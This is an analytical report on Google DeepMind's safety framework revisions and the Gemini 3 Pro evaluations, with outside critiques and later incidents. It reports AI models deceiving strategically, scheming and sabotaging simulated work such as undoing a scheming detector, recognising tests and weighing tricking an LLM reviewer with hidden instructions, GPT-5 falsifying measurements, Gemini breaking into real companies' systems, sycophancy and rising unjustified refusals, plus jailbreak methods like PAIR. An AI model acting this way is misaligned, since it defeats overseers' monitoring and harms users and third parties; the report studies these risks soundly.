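Google adopted version 3 on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before it released Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered the CBRN alert in August, under the previous version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that the model had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios to trigger the alert, and that Google needed further study to tell whether it had reached the CCL. Google released the model with extra safeguards and later concluded that it had not reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and generally stronger model, did not trigger the alert.

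Google had meanwhile redefined the levels. The older wording below comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), slightly shortened.

| Area | Version 2, February 2025 | Version 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Significantly assists an attacker with few resources, substantially raising the ability to cause mass casualties | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
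| Cyberattacks | Cuts the resources a high-impact attack needs to a tenth or less | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research (acceleration) | Speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If an attack would kill 10,000 people and a model raises its chance from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the model adds ten expected deaths. A model with far more knowledge of biology might add none, because the attackers still could not get the materials or make the laboratory work succeed. Google argues that the new definitions measure what matters in the real world, while the old ones concentrated on what a model can do in isolation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening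 our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google wanted to single out the threats that need the strictest governance.

The argument is sound, and the new CBRN level is stricter in one respect, since it also covers attackers with medium resources. But no test can measure expected harm directly, so the decision now depends more on expert estimates, which Google calls highly uncertain. The definitions also no longer include two numerical criteria, the tenfold saving and the doubled rate of progress.

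Google did not publish an assessment of Gemini 3 Pro under the old rules or show whether 2.5 Deep Think would have reached the new alert threshold. The lack of an alert for Gemini 3 Pro is therefore not evidence that it had less relevant knowledge than 2.5 Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better on questions about DNA cloning. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place, which limited the practical effect of the rule change.

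Version 2 had also mentioned that Google might put a model's release or further development on hold if it lacked adequate safeguards. The matching passage in version 3 leaves this out, although a model at a CCL still needs approval before release. In other ways version 3 goes further. It added manipulation to the list of risks, and it requires a safety case before Google makes large-scale internal use of a model that has reached a CCL for AI research. (Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower levels for less extreme risks.)

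### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Google began with multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry. It asked each one several times with the answers in a different order, so that a habit of picking, say, the second option would not distort the result. A model that lacks the basic facts cannot give an attacker much help, so a low score would be reassuring, but a high score means less because an attack requires far more than facts. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory biology, and showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. These scores could not rule out the CCL, so Google had to rely on other evidence.

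It also asked the model open-ended questions covering attackers with different resources, equipment and aims. The answers were mostly accurate, but they offered little beyond what is already on the web and lacked the detail that an attacker with low or medium resources would need. Any help they gave was mainly in saving time.

In the red-teaming exercise, experts played the attacker and worked through detailed scenarios stage by stage. They tried to extract useful information and compared it with a summary of what the internet alone could provide. They found minimal benefit in all four fields. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information.

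Experts make good red-teamers because they know what to ask and can spot mistakes, but they are less able to judge how much a model would help a beginner. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing a procedure and seldom write down, so a beginner might fail at a procedure even after a model has explained it perfectly.

In a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, novices attempted physical laboratory work related to a biological threat. Some had help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a control group had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial. The trial is the most direct kind of evidence Google cites, but it used the previous model, its results were preliminary, and Google gives no figures from them.

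The outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training, but that it gave minimal help to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. The testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second of four levels from minimal to catastrophic.

Google's conclusion fits these findings if a typical attacker has little training. But a group with modest funds can include a trained biologist, the kind of person the model helps. How much risk the saved time adds is a matter of judgement, and Google judged it too little to reach the CCL.

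### Cyberattacks

The cyber tests produced the clearest numbers and were the only ones to trigger an alert. Google and an outside partner built 50 challenges that test four skills: reconnaissance, making tools, using tools and staying hidden. In a typical hard challenge, an agent has to write a program that exploits a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

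A challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. Suppose it has only a 2% chance per attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁷⁵ ≈ 0.78

so it would probably pass a challenge that it fails 98% of the time. A score of 11 out of 12 therefore does not mean that the model reliably does the work of a professional. Counting this way still makes sense for a safety test, because an attacker who can try again cheaply needs only one success. It makes less sense where a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

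The number of attempts also varied between models. At the same 2% success rate per attempt, 2.5 Deep Think would pass a hard challenge 64% of the time with its 50 attempts, and 2.5 Pro would pass 87% of the time with its 100. Google writes that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from more attempts than earlier generations, but it had fewer than 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro did have longer runs and extra tools, including web search, which may explain some of the rise from 6 to 11. Google accepts that the comparison is not exact and says it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep the conditions the same, which is the right priority when the aim is to avoid missing a danger.

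On two of the 11 challenges, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts still counted both challenges as solved, because they thought the shortcuts made the work only slightly easier and the model could probably have succeeded without them.

Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for models and had prepared 13 harder ones. Each simulates a complete attack in several stages, such as finding a way in, mapping the network and then breaking into a second machine. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded from this that the model was below the CCL.

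An all-or-nothing score can hide a good deal of ability. Take an attack with five stages and an agent that gets through each stage a quarter of the time. It completes the whole attack in

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001

or one attempt in 1,000. If it made 75 attempts at each of the 13 challenges, 975 in total, the chance that all of them would fail is about 39%. The CCL is about help to human attackers, who could do a difficult stage themselves and leave the rest to the model. The number of stages Gemini 3 Pro completed would say more about this than the zero does, but Google did not publish it. It called the results preliminary and hoped to give more details later.

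The outside testers found the model faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code), but it still struggled with hard tasks.

Google kept its cyber safeguards in place because of the alert. They are meant to block answers that give concrete help with an attack, while allowing textbook knowledge, analysis of published flaws and defensive work. Internal and external red teams tried to bypass the safeguards, but Google does not report how often they succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same alert threshold in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*.

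### Manipulation

Google tested persuasion on 610 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Of these, 421 chatted with a model that Google had instructed to win them over to a particular position. The instructions also described manipulative techniques that the model was allowed, but not required, to use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic.

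*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Participants rate their view of a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the model. If someone starts at 60 and the model argues in favour, a move to 90 counts as a strengthened belief. If the model argues against, a final rating below 50 counts as a flipped belief. Participants can then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a charity. The researchers reveal at the end that neither the petition nor the charity exists.

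Google reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in the two groups. If the outcome occurs for a share p₁ of the people who talked to the model and p₀ of those who read the flashcards, the ratio is

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3*, quotes two ratios from Google's chart, 3.44 and 3.57, and points out that Google left out the rates behind them. This matters a great deal, as a ratio of 3.5 shows:

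| Flashcard group | Model group | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| 40% | 70% | 30 points |

The model changes the outcome for about one person in nine in the top row and almost one in three in the bottom row. A reader cannot tell from the ratio which row is closer to the truth. Google says the results were not near the alert threshold, but it does not give the threshold either.

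Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models, but this doesn't show that they were equally persuasive. Even if each model had talked to 421 people, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 7 points between them, so the study could easily miss a real difference of that size.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, whether or not Google had told it to persuade, but Google saw no sign that this made it more effective. Later and much larger studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, also suggest that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make a model more persuasive. In conversations about public policy, Gemini 3 Pro used cues such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers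 told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. It changed people's views about equally often in both cases. Much of its effect may therefore come from ordinary argument, though the experiment does not separate this from manipulation.

Those studies also suggest that the British result does not reliably predict results in other places or on other topics. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In a task about food supplements, people who talked to the model when it had only a hidden goal were less likely to become more confident in their choice than people who read flashcards.

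Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. They found a low rate of overtly harmful answers, but Google does not say what the rate was.

### Automating AI research

To test AI research skills, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, each of which takes a human engineer several hours. It left out two that need internet access. An agent had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and on most tasks only its best result counted. To estimate the uncertainty, Google made 24 runs, repeatedly drew 16 at random and recorded the best result of each draw. On one task, the agent cannot see its own score and so could not choose its best attempt, so Google used the average.

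Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the five tasks and about the same on the others. Thezvi reads Google's chart as showing that Gemini 3 Pro beat the human result on two of the tasks. Google DeepMind said the overall score was still "substantially below the alert threshold".

Google's conclusion is easiest to accept here because the test covers so much less than the CCL requires. In August, 2.5 Deep Think averaged 0.96 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human-written solution, and Google judged that it had not reached a CCL. Solving a well-defined problem in an afternoon is a small part of a research team's work, which also includes choosing the problem, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. Even a model that does well on RE-Bench might be unable to replace such a team, so one that falls short is very unlikely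 to.

The outside testers looked at a different danger, that a model working on AI research might secretly sabotage it. They found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but it didn't consistently succeed when the sabotage took many steps. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way while Google used it internally.

### Stealth, situational awareness and deception

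Google reasons that a model would need two abilities to do serious damage against its developers' wishes. The first is situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own setup. The second is stealth, the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Each test gives an agent a task it can complete only by using one of these abilities, for example by noticing a restriction on itself and changing it, or by pursuing a hidden aim without arousing suspicion.

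Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of the 4 stealth tests, the same totals as 2.5 Deep Think. Google left a fifth stealth test out of 2.5 Deep Think's score because previous models had already solved it. If Gemini 3 Pro can solve it too, its full score is 2 out of 5. Gemini 3 Pro improved on two of the awareness tests and did much worse than its predecessors on one stealth test. Google ran these tests on the earlier version of the model.

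In addition to the capability tests, other outside testers examined how the model tends to behave when deception or sabotage would bring an advantage. They checked, among other things, whether it would mislead users or developers about its own actions. According to Google DeepMind, they found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts agreed that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour when the model works as an agent, but they thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

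Google does not say how often the model deceived or in what circumstances, so it is hard to know how worried to be. Its reassurance also depends on the model's lack of skill, so it would not apply to a later model with the same tendency and more skill. Three months later, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved on the tests for misalignment and AI research but was too inconsistent to reach a CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

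### Signs that the model knew it was in a test

All these tests rely on the model performing as well as it can. A model that recognises a safety test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Google searched for sandbagging automatically in every area, and its staff also read transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests.

Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found no sandbagging, but it describes several transcripts in which the model clearly recognized that it was in an artificial environment. In one, it wrote, "This is likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". In another, it noticed that an email had an impossible time stamp, attributed this to the simulation and carried on without mentioning it. During a stealth test, it considered whether the reviewer might be another language model that it could trick with hidden instructions.

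In an initial review of the model's training transcripts, Google also found at least one similar case, in which the model reasoned that a long conversation might be a memory test. When a situation seemed contradictory or impossible, its reasoning sometimes became emotional. One chain of thought includes the line "My trust in reality is fading" and a text drawing of a figure flipping a table. Users later saw the same suspicion in ordinary work, when Gemini 3 Pro treated recent news as fiction.

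A test result can still be useful when the model recognises that it is being tested. Many of these environments were visibly artificial, and a model that says so may still do its best. But the transcripts show sandbagging only if the model writes down its intention, so Google's finding depends on whether the chain of thought fairly reflects the model's reasoning.

### Can people read and trust the model's thoughts?

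Google found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's chain-of-thought transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. It saw no decline from the previous generation.

How Google trained the model matters at least as much. A model rewarded for thoughts that look harmless might learn to write such thoughts and misbehave anyway, which would make the thoughts useless as a warning. Google says it mostly avoided such rewards. It trained Gemini 3 Pro on examples of reasoning written by other reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, it penalised long thoughts to make the model reason efficiently. It calculated all other rewards without looking at the thoughts, with "some minor exceptions" that it does not describe.

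A readable chain of thought can still leave out the real reason for an answer. Google claims only that the thoughts reflect the model's reasoning on tasks where it has to write down intermediate steps to succeed. In Google's published example, the model is asked how many of five animals swim better than they fly. It goes through the dolphin, eagle, penguin, tiger and hawk and answers three. The steps are clear, but a model this capable could probably have answered without them, so the example is little evidence of whether they reflect how it reached its answer.

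### Ordinary content safety

Google DeepMind's model card covers problems more common than questions about weapons, such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, encouragement of suicide and bad medical advice. It compares Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro on five automated tests. The results are easy to misread because a plus sign means improvement on some tests and decline on others.

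| Test | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | −10.4% | Better: fewer answers broke the rules |
| Safety in several languages | +0.2% | Slightly worse |
| Safety of answers about images | +3.1% | Worse |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9% | Better: the refusals were more objective in tone |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% | Worse: the model refused more harmless requests |

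The changes are in percentage points, and Google does not publish the underlying rates. A fall of 10.4 points implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in at least 10.4% of its answers to the text prompts. Such tests usually consist of prompts that invite a bad answer, so the rate in everyday use should be far lower.

Google labelled the three losses "non-egregious". Its staff had checked the answers that the automated system flagged and found the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor. The 0.2-point change could easily be noise. The larger improvement in text safety probably matters most because most people use the model through text, but it came with more needless refusals.

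Specialist teams also tried to provoke harmful answers by hand. They found Gemini 3 Pro similar to its predecessor or better on content safety, and it met Google's launch requirements for child safety. The card lists two main remaining risks. Users may still get around the safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, although Google says the model resists them better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The model's behaviour may also deteriorate over a long conversation, which a test with single prompts would miss.

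## How outsiders judged the safety report and the model

Google published Gemini 3 Pro's model card and safety report with the model. Eight months earlier, it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any safety documents, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a public promise. With the documents out on time, outsiders argued about their contents instead.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

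In 2024 Google and other AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to say whether outsiders, such as governments, had taken part in the testing.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on 25 March 2025. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the model had no safety report because the release was "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics also saw a breach of promises to the US government. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added details of specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

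The parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dated 29 August. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who tested each model and when. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had tested the model. But Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

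Google in effect met the first request with Gemini 3 Pro, because it published the safety documents immediately even though it called the release a preview. The documents contain no timetable for later reports and no dates for the outside tests.

### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reviewed both documents soon after the release. He found the safety report "highly frustrating to read" because Google repeatedly withheld figures that readers need. Most of his specific complaints are correct, but he sometimes drew conclusions that the missing figures cannot support.

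His sharpest objections were to the section on manipulation, where Google left out the rates behind its odds ratios and did not say how often the model used manipulative cues. Google also called the rate of overtly harmful answers in outside tests "low" without giving a number. With about 75,000 prompts, "low" could mean 75 harmful answers (0.1%) or 1,500 (2%).

Mowshowitz concluded that the real numbers must be bad. They may be, but companies also withhold figures out of legal caution or habit. He also seems to have misread one result. He thought Google was denying that the model significantly affected people's beliefs, but it was only the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro that was not significant.

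On cyberattacks, Mowshowitz complained that Google dismissed a near-perfect score on its old test by pointing to a new, harder test it did not show. This is fair, since Google published only a total for the new test. He was also troubled that the model had found unintended shortcuts in two of the older challenges. He wrote that Google had confirmed the model could solve them without the shortcuts, but Google's experts had only judged this likely.

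He believed that Gemini 3 probably gave attackers substantial help and that Google was playing this down. The first claim is compatible with Google's verdict, because Google's critical level requires extra expected harm on a severe scale, and a model can be very useful to criminals without reaching that level.

Mowshowitz worried about the biological threshold because Google had recalibrated its framework after an earlier Gemini model set off the alert, and Gemini 3 Pro then did not set it off. He accepted that models still lacked the practical laboratory skill an attacker needs, but he saw no good plan for noticing when that changed. Google has started on one by investing in laboratory trials with novices. But the only trial it cited used the previous model, and a trial gives little warning if it ends after the next model is out.

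Mowshowitz also objected to the heading "misalignment" for tests of stealth and situational awareness. These abilities would make a misaligned model more dangerous, but a model can have bad aims without them. The distinction matters because Google used the model's weak scores to argue that its tendency to deceive was very unlikely to cause severe harm. A capable agent that deceives clumsily can still ruin someone's work. Mowshowitz agreed that the risk was not catastrophic but doubted that the lack of stealth was the reason.

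Mowshowitz approved of some of the report. He thought Google was right to treat manipulation as a top-level risk, which other major developers did not do. He also accepted the report's conclusions on automated AI research and sabotage. He saw no "frontier safety problem" with Gemini 3 and did not think releasing it was a mistake. But he complained that the model was relatively unsafe in everyday use, because it flattered people, made things up and gave them what it expected them to approve of.

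### Named testers without named findings

In the launch post, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that Google had given UK AISI early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others. This was more open than the first documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in the safety report, Google DeepMind attributes every outside test of Gemini 3 Pro to "third party evaluator(s)". The only outside tester it names is Panoplia Laboratories, which ran the laboratory trial with the older model.

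Readers therefore cannot tell which tester made which finding. The most worrying finding from outside testers was a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Apollo Research specialises in testing for deception, so it is an obvious candidate for the source, but Google has not confirmed this.

Neither Apollo Research nor UK AISI appears to have published its own findings on Gemini 3 Pro, though both have done so for rival models. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 submitting falsified measurements to auditors and breaking explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research. Examples like these let readers judge how artificial a test was and how serious the behaviour was, which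 they can't do from Google's one sentence on strategic deception.

### Independent tests of the model

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran six tests on each frontier model and averaged the results into a risk index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes them:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Willingness to help with biology questions that could have harmful uses |
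| Agent Red Teaming | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure makes a model knowingly give false answers |
| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest in the Center for AI Safety's safety rankings, with a score of 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth, although it led the center's rankings for text and vision ability. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wrote that Gemini was worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on jailbreaks, help with bioweapons, overconfidence, deception and harmful actions as an agent.

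The center tested all the models itself, so the comparison does not depend on what developers chose to report. But the index averages six tests of very different things. Scoring 30 points worse on overconfidence alone raises a model's index by 5 points, the same penalty as for 30 points on biology. Gemini 3 Pro often guessed instead of declining to answer, which probably hurt its rank. A rank also does not show how far apart the models were.

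Later studies of jailbreaks partly disagree about how well Gemini resisted them. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found a large improvement over Gemini 2.5, whose attack success rate had been 24.75%. In both of its sets of results on industrial safety, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded less than 4% of the time on average. *aiXamine* (2026) ranked Gemini 3 well behind its rivals:

| Model | Overall | PAIR attack | Average of the two other attacks |
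|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 98.5 | 96 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 75 | 97.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 78.1 | 38 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 70.4 | 20 | 95.5 |

Higher scores are better. Almost all the gap comes from PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request in response to the target's answers. Without PAIR, Gemini 3 would trail Claude by 4 points instead of 28. Gemini 3 thus resisted the other two kinds of attack well but usually failed against the adaptive one, which a determined attacker is more likely to resemble. This difference could also explain Gemini 3's better result in *ForesightSafety Bench*, if that benchmark's attacks adapted less.

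The weakness seems to have continued in the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports numerous universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many harmful requests, for that model and Grok 4.5. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evidence on deception is thinner. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes simulated jobs in which Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a chance to sabotage their work. In one, the model reviews changes to a program, including an upgrade to a detector of scheming AI. A model trying to avoid detection could find an excuse to undo the upgrade. In some versions, the testers deliberately gave the models misaligned goals.

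According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated red-teamer ran the test. The Gemini 3 models also wrote more reasoning related to scheming than the 2.5 models did. It is unclear how independent of Google this work was, and the rates are not specific to Gemini 3 Pro.

The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test, and this usually made them behave more safely, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher. If a model recognised half of the scenarios as tests and never misbehaved in those, an overall rate of 2.5% would mean 5% in the scenarios it took to be real. Sometimes recognition had the opposite effect, because the model treated the test as a measure of its skill at deception and tried to pass.

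Flattery is the hardest complaint to check. Google claimed at launch that Gemini 3 Pro showed "reduced sycophancy" (less flattery and undue agreement), but neither the model card nor the safety report contains a measurement of it. Among the center's tests, MASK comes closest to measuring it, since a model that gives in to pressure may also tell users what they want to hear. Gemini's MASK result is only one part of an average, so neither Mowshowitz's impression nor Google's claim has good evidence yet.

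### Grades for the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades companies rather than models. For the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), eight experts reviewed evidence on 35 indicators, including whistleblowing policies, outside testing and safety research. Google DeepMind got a C. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, ten days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the grade does not cover the model or its safety report.

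The table combines that edition with the Future of Life Institute's grades from the previous summer and from its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The highest ordinary grade, A, is worth 4 points.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Google DeepMind ranked third each time. Its score rose in December after it answered the institute's survey and shared details of its whistleblower policy. Between December and July, its grade rose from C to B− for sharing information but fell from C+ to C for its safety framework. The overall change of 0.07 points is too small to mean much, especially because the institute also changed some indicators.

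In December the reviewers advised Google to define measurable thresholds and to stop selecting and paying its own outside evaluators. Both recommendations address problems in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google writes there that it picks the testers for their expertise and that they use their own methods. This gives them some independence, but Google still decides which of their findings to publish.

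### Shorter reports and a revised framework

Google published less about the next model. The safety report on Gemini 3 Pro is 25 pages long. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) covers the same risks in about three pages and refers readers to the older report for details.

The short version reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The older model had therefore already slightly exceeded the human level of 1, while staying "substantially below" Google's alert threshold. On one task, the newer model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the human solution's 94. It also solved three tests of situational awareness almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently.

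For manipulation, Google again gave an odds ratio without the underlying rates. It reported that cyber skills had increased but not by how much, and the card omits the details Google had hoped to publish about the harder cyber test. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz called the summary much better than nothing but still "rather unacceptable" for a candidate frontier model.

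He was more critical of an upgrade to Deep Think that Google released shortly before Gemini 3.1 Pro. The upgrade scored much higher on benchmarks, but Google released it without safety results. Google said its framework did not require a new assessment, but that it had run extra tests and would share the results soon. They appeared in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought critics were missing a wider problem, which is that people can get more out of an existing model by paying for more computation. He argued that safety tests should therefore state what a model can do at a given cost. The card does this to a limited extent. Google found that, after accounting for cost, Deep Think performed considerably worse at cyber tasks than the standard setting.

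On 17 April 2026 Google adopted version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The main addition is tracked capability levels, which apply to "significant" harm instead of the "severe" harm that defines a critical level. Unlike alert thresholds, which are only early warnings, tracked levels require any model that reaches them to have its own risk assessment and safeguards in proportion to the danger. The two tracked levels so far cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stealth and situational awareness.

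*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier trigger and the stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminals who might steal a model. It also finds the new levels vague. The wording of the two weapons levels differs mainly in the use of "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain how to tell these apart. The framework allows outside involvement "as needed" but does not specify when it is needed or what the outsiders would see, so it does not resolve the complaint about anonymous testers.

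### The break-ins of May 2026

On 18 September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) explains that Irregular, a company that tests AI security, had built an exercise around a fictional company whose name matched a real internet domain. Some of the test environments also had internet access by mistake. In one run Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in two others it used login details from public code repositories.

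Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, that it caused no damage, and that its behaviour was not misalignment. The set-up supports the last claim, since the testers had asked for break-ins and had accidentally pointed the model at real targets. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, also mainly blamed human error. But Gemini recognised the mistake only after it had broken in, and an agent that checks who owns a system that late can do serious harm while trying to follow its instructions.

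The accounts do not identify the model as Gemini 3 Pro, and by May Google had newer models. The break-ins also do not contradict Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro could not complete the harder simulated attacks, because weak passwords and exposed login details are much easier to exploit. But they do show that a model can cause a real incident with fairly simple techniques.

Google had made sure the three companies knew, and Irregular said it had fixed the known faults and added safeguards. The public learned of the incident only after the Wall Street Journal reported it four months later. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised the silence in its headline. Sabin (2026) wrote in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed such a lapse. In July, two months before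 the news came out, the Future of Life Institute had raised Google's grade for sharing information.

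## Gemini 3 Flash and the price of strong models

Google released Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December 2025, 29 days after Gemini 3 Pro. The smaller model came close to Pro on most tests and cost developers a quarter as much per token.

Flash is the middle tier of Google's range, below Pro and above the cheaper Flash-Lite. Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default model in AI Mode and in the Gemini app, where it was free and replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash. Far more people therefore used Flash than Pro.

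### How close Flash came to Pro

Epoch AI gives Flash 152 points on its capabilities index and Pro 153. The best score on that index has been rising by one point roughly every 26 days. Flash ranked fourth of the 152 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time. Artificial Analysis gave Flash 71 on its own index, two points below Pro.

The table compares the two models on individual benchmarks, using Google's published scores and Epoch AI's records.

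| Benchmark | Flash, Google | Pro, Google | Flash, Epoch AI | Pro, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 33.7% | 37.5% | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.4% | 91.9% | 89% | 93% |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.2% | 81.0% | – | – |
| AIME 2025, no tools | 95.2% | 95.0% | – | – |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest problems) | – | – | 96% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 33.6% | 31.1% | 34% | 31% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.0% | 76.2% | 75% | 73% |

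Most of Flash's wins are too small to show that it was better. Its lead on ARC-AGI-2 is about three puzzles out of 120, and its lead on SWE-bench is nine problems out of 500, about one standard error. Epoch AI found a similar gap on SWE-bench in its own run, which makes a slight advantage in programming more likely. Flash still trailed GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on that test, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Gemini 3 Flash the default for search*.

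Like Pro, Flash often guessed, and its hallucination rate of 91% was three points higher than Pro's. It still ranked first on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience index because it answered more questions correctly than any other model.

Google did not repeat its tests for severe dangers on Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) argues that Pro's results were enough because Flash was less capable than Pro, which had reached none of the critical levels. That argument is reasonable for general ability but weaker for cyberattacks, the one area where Pro had crossed an alert threshold, because Flash was at least as good as Pro at programming.

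### How a smaller model can catch up

Google DeepMind says Gemini 3 Flash is "based on Gemini 3 Pro" but does not give its size or mention distillation, the usual method for passing a large model's abilities to a smaller one. Distillation is the most likely meaning of "based on", but this is an inference.

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the token that actually came next in a text. In distillation, a small model, the student, can learn from the probabilities that a large model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

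loss = −Σ p(token) · log q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", the text supplies only "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible and can learn more from the same text.

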